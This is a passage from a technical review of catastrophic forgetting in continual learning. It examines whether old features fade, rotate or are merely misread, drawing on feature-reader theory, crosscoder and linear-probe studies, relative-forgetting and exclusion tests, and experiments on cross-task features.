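Each task has its own $w$, but all tasks share the feature vectors. Training on task 2 adjusts both the new $w$ and the $\phi_i$ to reduce the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$. With step size $\eta$, the average change in a feature's vector is

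$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}-y)\,s_i\big]\, w = -\eta \Big( \sum_j \gamma_j\, \mathbb{E}[s_i s_j] - \beta_i \Big) w,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the new task's data. Here $\gamma_j = w \cdot \phi_j$ is how strongly the readout relies on feature $j$, and $\beta_i = \mathbb{E}[y\,s_i]$ is how well feature $i$ predicts the label. The vector always moves along the line of $w$. How far it moves depends on the prediction errors made while the feature is active.

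Suppose feature 1, learned in task 1, has the vector (1, 0) and feature 2 has the vector (0, 1). The new readout vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the step size is 0.1. The new labels are +1 and −1 equally often. Both features have strength 1 when they are on. Feature 1 is always on, so it carries no information about the label. Feature 2 is on only when the label is +1.

For inputs labelled −1, only feature 1 is on, so the prediction is 0.6, which is 1.6 too high. For inputs labelled +1, both features are on, so the prediction is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. The average error is 1.0. Feature 1 is on in both cases, so its vector changes by −0.1 × 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.06, −0.08) and ends up at (0.94, −0.08).

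The old readout from task 1, which points along (1, 0), now receives 0.94 from feature 1 instead of 1. Feature 2 has also moved slightly, to (−0.012, 0.984), so the old readout receives 0.928 when both features are on. Feature 1 still has a capacity of 0.99, so almost all of the damage after a single step is misalignment.

Feature 1 is uninformative in this example, but the trained readout still uses it. The loss reaches zero when feature 1 contributes −1 for both labels and feature 2 adds 2 for only one of them, which gives outputs of −1 and +1. Feature 1 becomes a constant offset, which is quite different from its role in task 1.

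### When a feature is safe

The size of the change depends on when the feature is active. Suppose that everything in the example stays the same, except that feature 1 is on for at most half of the inputs:

| When feature 1 is on in task 2 | Value of the bracket | Distance moved in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Only when the label is +1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Half the time, regardless of the label | 0.5 | 0.05 |
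| Only when the label is −1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The first row is Masip and colleagues' best case. If the new task never activates a feature, the feature gets no gradient and its vector does not change.

In the third row, the feature is active but uninformative, like legs when the task is to tell chairs from desks. Its $\beta_i$ is zero, so training on the new task does nothing to preserve it, and the errors determine how its vector moves.

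In the last row, the new readout initially treats feature 1 as evidence for +1, but the feature is now on only when the label is −1. This conflict produces the largest change in the table, and Masip and colleagues call it the worst case. But the update rule depends on task 1 only through the vectors that task 1 left behind, so reversing a feature's meaning causes a large first step only if the new readout starts by using the feature in its old sense. A freshly initialised readout may or may not do this. The size of the change also depends on how often the feature is on. The always-on feature in the worked example moved 0.10, further than the conflicting feature here.

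*Towards Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) is a theoretical analysis of a small convolutional network whose features are all perpendicular to one another. According to Masip and colleagues, forgetting also occurs in this analysis when a feature from the first task reappears strongly in the second but is not correlated with the labels.

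The feature-reader model takes as given all the features that any task needs and adjusts only their vectors. It can therefore explain how a network loses or misreads a feature, but not why the network might fail to learn one.

### Weight decay, more outputs and more layers

A feature that the new task doesn't use gets no gradient, but weight decay still shrinks its vector by a small fraction at each step. At 0.1% per step, the vector shrinks to 37% of its original length after 1,000 steps. If the feature doesn't overlap with others, its capacity stays at 1, but a readout learned on the old task receives only 37% of the original signal.

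Each output adds a readout, and each readout adds a direction in which a feature's vector can change. With one readout, the vector changes only along $w$, and its components perpendicular to $w$ stay the same. With $p$ readouts in a layer of $m$ dimensions, as few as $m - p$ dimensions may be unaffected. For example, five readouts in a layer of 20 dimensions may leave only 15 unaffected.

Depth weakens the protection further. In a deep network, a feature's vector is the product of all the layers before it, and these layers also produce the other features. Masip and colleagues conjecture that preserving a vector's direction takes coordination between all the layers, while a change in any single layer can shorten the vector. They therefore expect fading to be more common than rotation in deep networks.

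### What a shared head adds

So far each task has had its own readouts, and training on task 2 could not use those of task 1. With the single head of class-incremental learning, images of cows and horses also train the network to give low scores to cats and dogs. For the cross-entropy loss, Masip and colleagues derive the update

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta \Big[ \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{new}} \big(\mathbb{E}[p_c\, s_i] - \beta_{i,c}\big)\, w_c + \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{old}} \mathbb{E}[p_c\, s_i]\, w_c \Big],$$

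where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $\beta_{i,c}$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts that class. The second sum is the addition. It pushes every feature that is active on the new images away from the weight vectors of the old classes. If a furry cow gets a 0.3 probability of being a cat, training makes the fur feature count less towards "cat", and actual cats then get lower scores as well.

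The push weakens as the network assigns less probability to old classes for new images. At a probability of 0.01, it is thirty times weaker than at 0.3. With squared error, the push scales with the raw scores instead, so Masip and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may disturb old features less. The same errors also change the head's weights, which separately reduces accuracy.

Suppression is unlikely to account for most of the failure. The fine-tuning variant that left old classes out of the softmax had no suppression term, yet it ended barely more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning.

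### Tests on artificial data

Masip and colleagues tested the model on five tasks in sequence, with 80 features in a 20-dimensional layer and five readouts per task. Each feature was off in 90% of the inputs. They varied how many features the tasks shared, and whether a shared feature predicted the same labels in each task.

When the tasks used separate features, the network forgot almost nothing. When all the features were active in every task, forgetting depended on how the new task used them. The figures below show what share of its performance on earlier tasks the network lost on average.

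| Role of the shared features in later tasks | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.21 |
| Uninformative | 0.36 |
| Opposite | 0.33 |

Uninformative features did slightly worse than conflicting ones, although conflict is the worst case in theory. The two results are compatible because the theory concerns the size of a single update. Over thousands of steps, training favors keeping a feature whose role is reversed, because it is still useful, but not an uninformative one. This result best supports the idea that networks lose what the current task does not need.

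The network also lost performance when the features kept their old roles, but linear probes showed almost no loss of information. The feature vectors had grown by about 44%, so the old readouts received signals that were too strong. When the roles were reversed, the vectors grew by a similar amount, but probe performance fell by 0.16. Masip and colleagues attribute this drop to a rearrangement of the vectors that stopped interference between features from cancelling out.

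These results fit an earlier finding in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) that forgetting is greatest between tasks of intermediate similarity. Such tasks activate the old features but use them differently. Very different tasks activate different features, and very similar tasks use the same features in the same way.

Adding readouts increased both overlap and fading, as predicted. Adding layers to the encoder did far more damage. Masip and colleagues added these layers without any nonlinear functions, so the deeper encoders could not compute anything new. With shared but uninformative features, the deeper encoders lost nearly all of the old features' capacity. Some forgetting occurred even with separate features, mostly because the vectors grew and the old readouts no longer fitted them. The safety of inactive features therefore depends partly on the model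 having a single layer.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, reached a related conclusion using a nonlinear encoder and a replay buffer. They tracked the length of each feature's vector and its overlap with other features' vectors. Features that were both weakly encoded and heavily overlapped lost the most, while strongly encoded features were retained well even when they overlapped a lot. This fits the capacity formula, in which overlap harms short vectors most.

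Wasilewski and colleagues gave each task its own set of features. Under the basic feature-reader model, this should have protected the features from earlier tasks, but some still weakened, probably because all features in a multi-layer encoder depend on shared weights. They did not test how closely this weakening tracks accuracy. The equation they fitted to the data varied between runs, although the signs of its main terms did not.

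### Tracking features in a trained network

Researchers don't know in advance which features a real image classifier has, so they estimate them with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which does this for several networks at once. The networks share one list of features, but each network has its own vector for each feature. Applied to copies of a network saved after each task, a crosscoder shows how a feature's vector has rotated or changed length.

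Masip and colleagues trained a small Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks of two classes each. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds and trained a separate crosscoder for each. For every task, they tracked the five features that ranked highest on a combination of how well they predicted the labels and how much the head used them.

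In the task-incremental version, where each task had its own head, accuracy on old tasks fell while the overlap between features barely changed. The vectors of the important features grew during their own task and shrank in later ones. Masip and colleagues had switched off weight decay, so it did not cause the shrinking. The features stayed active in all five tasks, although their usefulness for prediction changed a great deal, so they were in the unsafe group. Many responded to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass. Asphalt is a plausible shortcut for telling trucks from dogs in task 1, and would also help to tell cars from cats in task 2.

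To separate fading from misalignment, Masip and colleagues built a new head for each old task from the current vectors of its important features. If the features had only rotated, this head should have restored the accuracy. It did so only for task 1, which shares features with task 2, and made little difference for the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy.

In the class-incremental version, the vectors shrank less than in the task-incremental version and the head's alignment with them declined more gradually, but the features overlapped more as new tasks arrived. This version is closest to the problem of telling cats from cows, which greater overlap between old and new features would make harder. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the lost accuracy the overlap caused, because Masip and colleagues report the rebuilt-head test only for the task-incremental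 version.

They call the results preliminary and warn that crosscoder features are approximations that can change with the random seed and the settings. They did not test how much this affects their conclusions. They also found that earlier layers gained capacity during later tasks, which they consider worth investigating because previous studies had found those layers to be stable. Ramasesh and colleagues, for instance, traced forgetting mainly to the deeper layers.

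A more specific doubt about the fading result is that some of the fading could be an artefact of how the crosscoder was trained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a language model before and after chat training. Because their crosscoder was trained with a penalty on vector length, it sometimes gave a feature a vector of length zero in one version of the model even though the feature was present there. A crosscoder that kept only the most active features largely avoided the problem. Masip and colleagues' crosscoder keeps only the six most active features for each input, but it also includes a small length penalty, so it could still make some features look weaker than they are. Their rebuilt heads used the same vectors and would have the same error.

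### How much can a linear map bring back?

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a network's features right after a task, kept it fixed, and counted the autoencoder features that became inactive after later tasks. They then fitted a linear map from the network's new activation vectors back to its old ones and counted again. This test does not depend on a crosscoder's vector lengths. The experiments used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in the task-incremental setting.

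Many features that had seemed deleted became active again after the mapping. With fine-tuning, however, the mapping restored only part of the accuracy on old tasks, and less as more tasks followed. No feature met the criterion for complete loss, but that criterion was very strict because a feature counted as lost only if a classifier could not predict its presence at all.

This makes it less certain that fading removes information. A fitted map can amplify a weak signal and cancel some of the overlap, which a head built from five estimated vectors may not do. But the two studies used different networks, which could also explain why their results differ.

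If damage to feature vectors causes forgetting, protecting those vectors should reduce it, as Masip and colleagues suggest. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) tried a version of this approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. After each task, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the features of stored images, found the directions to which the autoencoder was most sensitive, and penalised later changes along those directions.

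With a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, protection based on the latest stored images gave a class-incremental accuracy of 27.6%. Keeping the protection from all earlier tasks raised this to 51.4%, and adding training on the stored images raised it to 76.0%. Preserving old features therefore accounted for only part of the improvement. Training on the stored images gives the head examples of old classes and also lets it learn old and new classes together, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two produced the rest.

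### Do the features become less varied?

Instead of following individual features, Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, measured how many directions a layer uses overall. Their measure is the effective rank. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a matrix of activation vectors, which describe how strongly the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

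$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the total and three others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Zhu and Jin call a severe drop in effective rank "representational collapse".

Zhu and Jin trained four types of network, two on handwritten digits in the task-incremental setting and two on CIFAR-100 in twenty class-incremental tasks. In a fully connected network fine-tuned on the digits, the effective rank of the last hidden layer fell from about 45 after task 2 to about 12 after task 4, while forgetting rose sharply. In a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the effective rank fell to what they describe as nearly zero, although the formula's minimum is 1. A replay buffer of 2,000 images kept the rank high in both networks and greatly reduced forgetting.

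Zhu and Jin conclude from a correlation that collapse drives forgetting. Replay changes many things at once, and they did not vary the effective rank on its own to see whether accuracy changed with it. Their convolutional network with a recurrent memory also breaks the pattern. It had a low effective rank under every training method, yet when fine-tuned it forgot less than the fully connected network, whose rank began much higher.

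Their CIFAR-100 test may have been easier than the class-incremental setting they describe. Fine-tuned networks scored about 20% in the later tasks, but a network that recognises only the latest five classes would score at most 5% after the final task. Guessing among the five classes of a known task would give 20%.

Even a reliable drop in effective rank would not show which features a network had lost. Neural collapse can lower the rank of a network that has just learned a few classes well, and a network could replace old features with an equal number of new ones and keep the same rank. Zhu and Jin acknowledge that they did not check whether the remaining directions were the right ones. A high rank also does not mean that the features are easy to tell apart. In Wasilewski and colleagues' experiments, the tasks with sparser features had both a higher effective rank and more overlap between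 individual features.

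## Are old features lost, or only misread?

Linear probes directly measure how much of an old task a network could still solve with a better head, which effective rank and individual feature vectors do not show. Two groups that used probes reached nearly opposite conclusions. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, concluded that features often lose little. Hess and colleagues replied that features lose almost everything they gained from training on a task. Their measurements hardly conflict, and the groups disagree mainly about what to compare a probe's score with.

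### How much a new head recovers

In a thought experiment by Davari and colleagues, shuffling the order of the features before they enter an old head makes the head fail completely, although the features still hold the same information. They therefore defined representation forgetting as the drop in the accuracy of the best linear classifier for a task between the end of that task and some later point. They estimated this drop with probes trained on all the training data of the old task. Their experiments were task-incremental, so each task had its own head.

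In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. Right after task 1, it classified about 82% of that task's test images correctly with every training method. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the same images after task 10. Learning without Forgetting, a form of distillation, trains the network to keep giving its old outputs while it learns new classes.

| Training method | Network's own head | New probe |
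|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3 | 76.0 |

Fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy by 61 points, and a probe, a new head trained on the same features, recovered 44 of them. The choice of method also affects the probe's accuracy much less. Fine-tuning trails the larger replay buffer by 40 points with the network's own head and by 11 with the probe. Making the fine-tuned network four times as wide left its own accuracy almost unchanged, at 21.2%, but raised the probe's to 70.5%.

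Results were similar for a network trained first on ImageNet and then on photographs of indoor scenes. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.6% to 53.6% with fine-tuning and to 65.3% with Learning without Forgetting. Probes of the networks' features scored 66.4% and 68.0% respectively, so the advantage of Learning without Forgetting shrank from about 12 points to less than two.

Davari and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, in which a network learns one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other. Ramasesh and colleagues had compared the features before and after the second half with a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score was only 0.22 in the last block of layers, which looked like severe forgetting. But the accuracy of a probe on that block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, which shows that features can change greatly and still separate the old classes.

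Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, reached the same conclusion with a four-layer convolutional network and examined what kind of change in the features made the old heads fail. They aligned the new features with the old ones using only rotation, shifting and uniform rescaling, then applied the original head. This closed about half of the gap between the original head and a newly trained one. The other half came from changes that distort the arrangement of the features, which a new linear head can accommodate but these operations cannot undo.

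### What the network could do before the task

A probe can also use features that the network never learned from the task being probed. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a probe on the first block of layers alone scored 64.6% on the old classes after the second half of training. The whole network, with its original head, scored 63.6%. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which a network would learn from almost any set of photographs.

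An online version of the CIFAR-100 experiment shows the difficulty more clearly. Right after task 1, the network classified only 18.6% of that task's images correctly. Nine tasks later, a probe scored 39.8% on them. Later tasks may have improved the features, or the thoroughly trained probe may have used information in them that the network's head did not. In either case, the 39.8% cannot measure what the network remembered from task 1.

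Hess and colleagues therefore compare what the network lost with what it had gained. Let $a_{k,j}$ again be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$, whether from the network's own head or from a probe. The relative forgetting of task $j$ after $n$ more tasks is

$$R_{n,j} = \frac{a_{j,j} - a_{j+n,j}}{a_{j,j} - a_{j-1,j}}.$$

The numerator is the usual absolute drop. The denominator is the improvement that training on task $j$ brought. A value of 0 means that the network kept the whole improvement, and a value of 1 that it is back where it started. Here is an invented case with five classes per task:

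| | Before the task | Right after it | Several tasks later | Absolute drop | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own head | 20% | 86% | 24% | 62 points | 0.94 |
| Probe | 72% | 86% | 73% | 13 points | 0.93 |

The untrained head starts at chance accuracy, while the probe starts at 72% because features from earlier tasks already separate the new classes fairly well. The probe's 13-point drop and the head's 62-point drop therefore both erase nearly all of the accuracy gained by training on the task.

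Hess and colleagues tested this on Split MiniImageNet, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a ResNet-18 on 19 of the tasks in sequence and held out the last as an unseen task. They repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the classes. On most tasks, the features lost nearly all the accuracy they had gained, and relative forgetting was at least as high for the probe as for the network's own head. The first few tasks were the exception. For task 1, the probe's losses levelled off after one or two further tasks, while the head's continued to grow.

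Davari and colleagues drew most of their figures from task 1, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. They saw similar curves for tasks 2, 3 and 5, but they measured those as absolute drops too. Their tables don't give the probe's score before each task, so readers can't calculate the relative loss from them.

The relative measure also has a weakness, because it divides by a number that can be small. In the invented example, a two-point error in the last score would shift relative forgetting by 0.14 for the probe but only 0.03 for the head. Researchers have not settled on either measure. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) describes representation forgetting as a concept not yet well established, and *Heads collapse, features stay* defines its "deep" forgetting as an absolute fall in probe accuracy.

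In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) independently found the same pattern on other data. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tracked a probe for task 5. Its accuracy soon fell back to where it had been before the network trained on that task.

The experiment by Anthes and colleagues fits less well. They too measured the probe's accuracy on each task before the network learned it. Accuracy jumped when the network learned the task, then stayed above the earlier level for the rest of training. They had pretrained their network on CIFAR-10, and it was much shallower than a ResNet-18. Either difference might make features more durable. But learning later tasks could also have kept accuracy above the earlier level by improving the network's features for the old classes, even if it had not retained what it first learned about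 them.

### A network that skipped the task

To separate what a network remembers of a task from what it learns from other tasks, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with that task left out. The second network can't remember anything specific to the missing task, but it can learn whatever the other tasks share with it. The full network's probe accuracy on the missing task minus the second network's shows how much training on that task contributed. The table gives this difference, as a fraction of test images, for four of the nine tasks they tested.

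| Task left out | Right after the task | After all 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 0.153 | 0.012 |

Across all nine tasks, the initial advantage was between 0.12 and 0.23, and the final advantage was at most 0.023. Small advantages may remain for some tasks, but the errors are too large to tell. Task 1's features seemed to last, but the first row shows that a network never trained on those classes ended up separating them equally well.

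In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a new head recovered 44 points. If the result above carries over to that experiment, a better head could restore most of the lost accuracy, but training on task 1 contributed little to the features it would use. Both camps would then be right about what they measured. The 44 points are relevant to repairing an old classifier, while the table above is the better guide for anyone who wants a network that builds up knowledge from each task.

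Filus and colleagues did not run this control either. They recovered many seemingly deleted features by fitting a linear map from new activations to old ones. Because they fitted the map on data from the old task, it could in principle have rebuilt some of the old features from general ones. Repeating the fit with a network trained without that task would show how often this happens.

The exclusion test is also limited because it compares scores, and two networks can reach the same score with different features. The full network might still hold some detail from task 5 that duplicates what it learned elsewhere, which the test would miss. The test also cannot distinguish a shared feature that the network kept throughout from one it lost and relearned.

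### Why shared features last

The account of narrow, task-driven features predicts this pattern. A feature for fur or wheels helps in many tasks, so later training keeps reinforcing it, unlike a feature for slit pupils. In the feature-reader model of Masip and colleagues, the slit-pupil feature would still not fade or become misaligned as long as new images never activated it. The exclusion test found almost nothing specific to any task after 19 tasks, which suggests that this protection has little effect in a deep network trained on natural photographs.

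Sharing also explains why accuracy on an old task can rise without any rehearsal. Davari and colleagues trained some networks with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away. The probe's accuracy on task 1 fell at first and then, in some sequences, slowly rose while the network trained on other classes. Retaining old features cannot raise accuracy, so the new tasks must have supplied useful ones. Hess and colleagues applied their exclusion test to this loss and to Barlow Twins, a method that learns without labels. With both, training on a task gave only a small advantage, which had shrunk to almost zero on average by the end.

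### What forgetting costs on a new task

If a network forgets only details that matter to one old task, the loss may be harmless when the goal is good general features. Hess and colleagues tested this by saving a copy of the network after every task. At the end, they joined the feature vectors from all the copies into one vector and trained a single probe on it. The copies learn one task at a time, just as the fine-tuned network does, but their combined features include those that the fine-tuned network later forgets.

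On the unseen task, the saved copies improved by a relative 27.4% after the first task, and the fine-tuned network by 9.3%. Compared with a network with random weights, the gains were 36.5 and 24.9 percentage points. A longer feature vector makes it easier for a linear probe to separate classes, so Hess and colleagues also compressed the joined vector to the length of a single one. The compressed vector did slightly worse than the full one but still clearly beat fine-tuning. The details that a network forgets would thus have helped with classes it had not been trained on.

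Joint training would have been a less informative comparison here. A jointly trained network forgets nothing, but it also contrasts each class with many more classes, which may teach it different features. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026) later found that saved copies still fall short of a network trained on all the data together.

### Do the usual remedies keep features?

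Hess and colleagues then tested four standard remedies on the same sequence. Replay stored 20 images per class. Memory Aware Synapses penalises changes to the weights that most affect the network's output. Learning without Forgetting uses distillation. PackNet reserves and freezes some of the weights for each task, leaving the rest for later tasks. The figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Probe accuracy right after learning a task | Gain on the unseen task |
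|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Replay | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |
| Saved copies | 86.4 | 36.5 |

Replay and weight protection lowered relative forgetting but produced general features no better than those from fine-tuning. The first column suggests that these networks forgot less because they had learned less from each task. Storing 100 images per class raised replay's gain to 30.9 points, yet the exclusion test still found little that was specific to an old task.

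Distillation did best among the four. It barely impaired learning of the current task, and the exclusion test showed that the network retained some task-specific information. Filus and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their linear map fully restored the old accuracy only for networks trained with Learning without Forgetting.

PackNet forgot nothing but gained the least on the unseen task. Hess and colleagues suspect that its separate sets of weights make the features for one task unlike those for another, so little transfers. Preventing forgetting is therefore not enough to build general features.

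### Forgetting in a sound classifier

In *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*, Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) attribute forgetting to the classification head. They used the 50 largest classes from each of two collections of sound recordings, AudioSet and FSD50K. A convolutional network learned 30 classes first and then four groups of five. Because a recording can contain several sounds at once, the network gave each class an independent probability instead of using a softmax across classes.

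They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is higher when the network ranks recordings that contain a sound above those that do not. The table shows the average change in a task's score, in points, between the end of that task and later evaluation, with the classes in random order. The kernels in the last two rows are the small filters that make up a convolutional layer.

| Method | AudioSet | FSD50K |
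|---|---|---|
| Freeze the extractor after task 1, train only the head | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Distillation | −3.5 | −6.8 |
| Protect the top 12.5% of kernels | −17.2 | −21.8 |
| Protect all kernels | −13.8 | −13.3 |

Casciotti and Mesaros call the first method "fine-tuning", though it is almost the opposite of fine-tuning as the term is used for image classifiers, where the whole network keeps changing. They conclude from the first method's success that forgetting happens mainly in the head and that features from earlier tasks remain usable.

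The table doesn't establish this. They computed the training loss on the current task's classes only, and each class had its own output, so training on new sounds produced no gradient for the head's weights for old ones. With the extractor frozen too, the old scores could hardly change, which makes a performance loss close to zero almost inevitable. The large losses appeared in the networks whose extractors could still change in some respect, which suggests that the extractor caused them.

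The last row is odd, since protecting every kernel should have come close to freezing the extractor. The normalisation layers, which rescale the features between convolutions, may explain this. Casciotti and Mesaros mention freezing these layers only for the first method. If they kept changing in the others, the old head would have received features on a new scale, which would be readout misalignment. A linear probe could have tested this, but the study did not use one.

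Its results do support the narrower claim that features learned from the first 30 classes were good enough for the next 20. The frozen network came within 5.5 points of a jointly trained reference on new AudioSet tasks and within 7.9 on FSD50K, closer than any other method. This is compatible with the MiniImageNet results because the sound network was trained on 60% of all classes in its first task, whereas the MiniImageNet network was trained on 5%. A broad first task teaches many of the features that later tasks need, and freezing preserves them. The sounds in each experiment also came from a single collection, and Casciotti and Mesaros limit their conclusion to tasks drawn from the same distribution.

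### What a probe on old data can show

A high probe score shows that a linear head could solve the task with the current features, but not that the network could find that head by itself. For example, in Davari and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on all of task 1's data scored 70.4% after ten CIFAR-100 tasks with the contrastive loss. When they instead kept five images per class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, accuracy was 48.0%. Without stored images, even this simpler method would be impossible.

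The score also needs a suitable baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the technique, reports that some researchers use a randomised version of the network. For forgetting, the most informative baseline is a network trained the same way but without the task in question. The survey also notes that a network may encode a property without using it for its own task. A low score is only weak evidence that information is gone, as *Excess Separability* (2026) also points out. In Filus and colleagues' experiments, a simple nonlinear map did not recover significantly more than a linear one, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that much information remained undetected there.

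For class-incremental learning, it matters most which classes the probe has to choose among. In the relative-forgetting and exclusion tests, as in Davari and colleagues' main tests, the probe chose only among the classes of one task. The network that had learned only colour would show no forgetting by either measure, even though it still could not tell a red square from a red circle. Davari and colleagues leave the class-incremental setting to future work.

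A probe can cover all classes at once. *Towards Diverse Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* (2022) evaluates feature extractors by retraining the final layer on the entire training set, so that this layer has to separate classes from different tasks. A low score on such a test could mean either that the network lost the features it needed or that it never learned them.

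## Were the features that separate tasks ever learned?

In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021), Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues tested how much cross-task features matter by training pairs of networks that differ only in whether their features ever have to separate classes from different tasks.

### Two ways to use the same stored images

Both networks learn CIFAR-100 in sequence with a replay buffer. For an image of class $y$ from task $\tau$, seen during round $t$, the two losses are

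$$L_{\text{all}} = -\log \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{c\,\in\,C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_t} e^{o_c}}, \qquad L_{\text{within}} = -\log \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{c\,\in\,C_\tau} e^{o_c}}.$$

The first loss trains the network to score a stored cat image higher as a cat than as a dog, a cow or a horse. The second compares the score for "cat" only with the score for "dog", even if there are cows in the same batch. After each task, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained the head on the buffer alone, with equal numbers of images per class. They used the all-class loss for both networks in this step, so a difference in final accuracy has to come from the features.

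The table gives final accuracy in per cent. "All data" means the buffer keeps every old training image. The ImageNet rows use a subset of 100 classes.

| Setting | Old images kept | All-class loss | Within-task loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 20 per class | 40.6 | 34.8 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | all data | 66.8 | 56.6 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 20 per class | 34.2 | 26.8 | 7.4 |
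| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | all data | 67.0 | 51.8 | 15.2 |
| ImageNet, 25 tasks | 20 per class | 31.7 | 26.4 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, 25 tasks | all data | 70.6 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

Cross-task features matter. Both networks have all the data available, so neither should forget, but the one trained without comparing classes across tasks scores 10 points lower. The gap grows to 15 points with 20 tasks, which makes sense because each class then shares a task with only four others instead of nine.

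However, most of the shortfall has other causes. In the ten-task run, the all-class network with 20 stored images per class scores about 26 points lower than the one with all the data. The within-task networks show a gap of about 22 points between the same two buffer sizes, and a lack of cross-task comparisons can't explain that gap because neither network makes such comparisons. This leaves only about 4 of the 26 points for cross-task features that a larger buffer would have taught. The same subtraction leaves about 8 of 33 points for 20 tasks and 3 of 39 for ImageNet.

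The 22 points combine more than one effect. A head trained on 20 images per class is worse than one trained on hundreds, whatever the features, and a small buffer also does less to maintain and improve the features within each task. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues emphasise the second effect. With both losses, enlarging the buffer raised accuracy with the task known and the share of images that the network placed in the right task. The all-class loss's advantage in placing images stopped growing at about 50 stored images per class. They conclude that improving the features within tasks would help the network place images in the right task more than further work on cross-task features would.

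With only five stored images per class, however, the all-class loss scored lower than the within-task loss, at 19.1% against 20.1% in ten tasks and 12.5% against 15.1% in twenty. A likely reason is that the all-class loss compares a handful of images from each old class with hundreds from each new one, which biases the features towards the new classes. The within-task loss avoids this because it only compares classes from the same task.

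The comparison may also understate how much sequential training reduces accuracy. The within-task network with all the data never contrasts cats with cows, but it has to use one set of features to separate both cats from dogs and cows from horses. Across ten tasks, this produces features varied enough for 56.6% accuracy on a hundred classes. A network that sees one task at a time doesn't need features that work for all the tasks at once, so the 10-point gap measures the value of contrasting classes across tasks, not the value of training on all the tasks together.

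### Cumulative forgetting

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also argue that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in this setting. They base this on cumulative forgetting, the measure that keeps the set of candidate classes fixed. Let $b_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on all images from tasks 1 to $j$, after training on tasks 1 to $k$, when the network may choose only among the classes of tasks 1 to $j$. The cumulative forgetting of the first $j$ tasks is

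$$\max_{l \le k} b_{l,j} - b_{k,j},$$

and the reported figure is its average over all $j < k$. The table compares it with the classic measure for the all-class loss on CIFAR-100, in percentage points.

| Stored images per class | Classic, 10 tasks | Cumulative, 10 tasks | Classic, 20 tasks | Cumulative, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
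| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

With 20 images per class, the network appears to lose 28.8 points by the classic measure and 0.4 by the cumulative one. It can separate the first thirty classes about as well after task 10 as after task 3. Two other replay methods also had stable cumulative accuracy.

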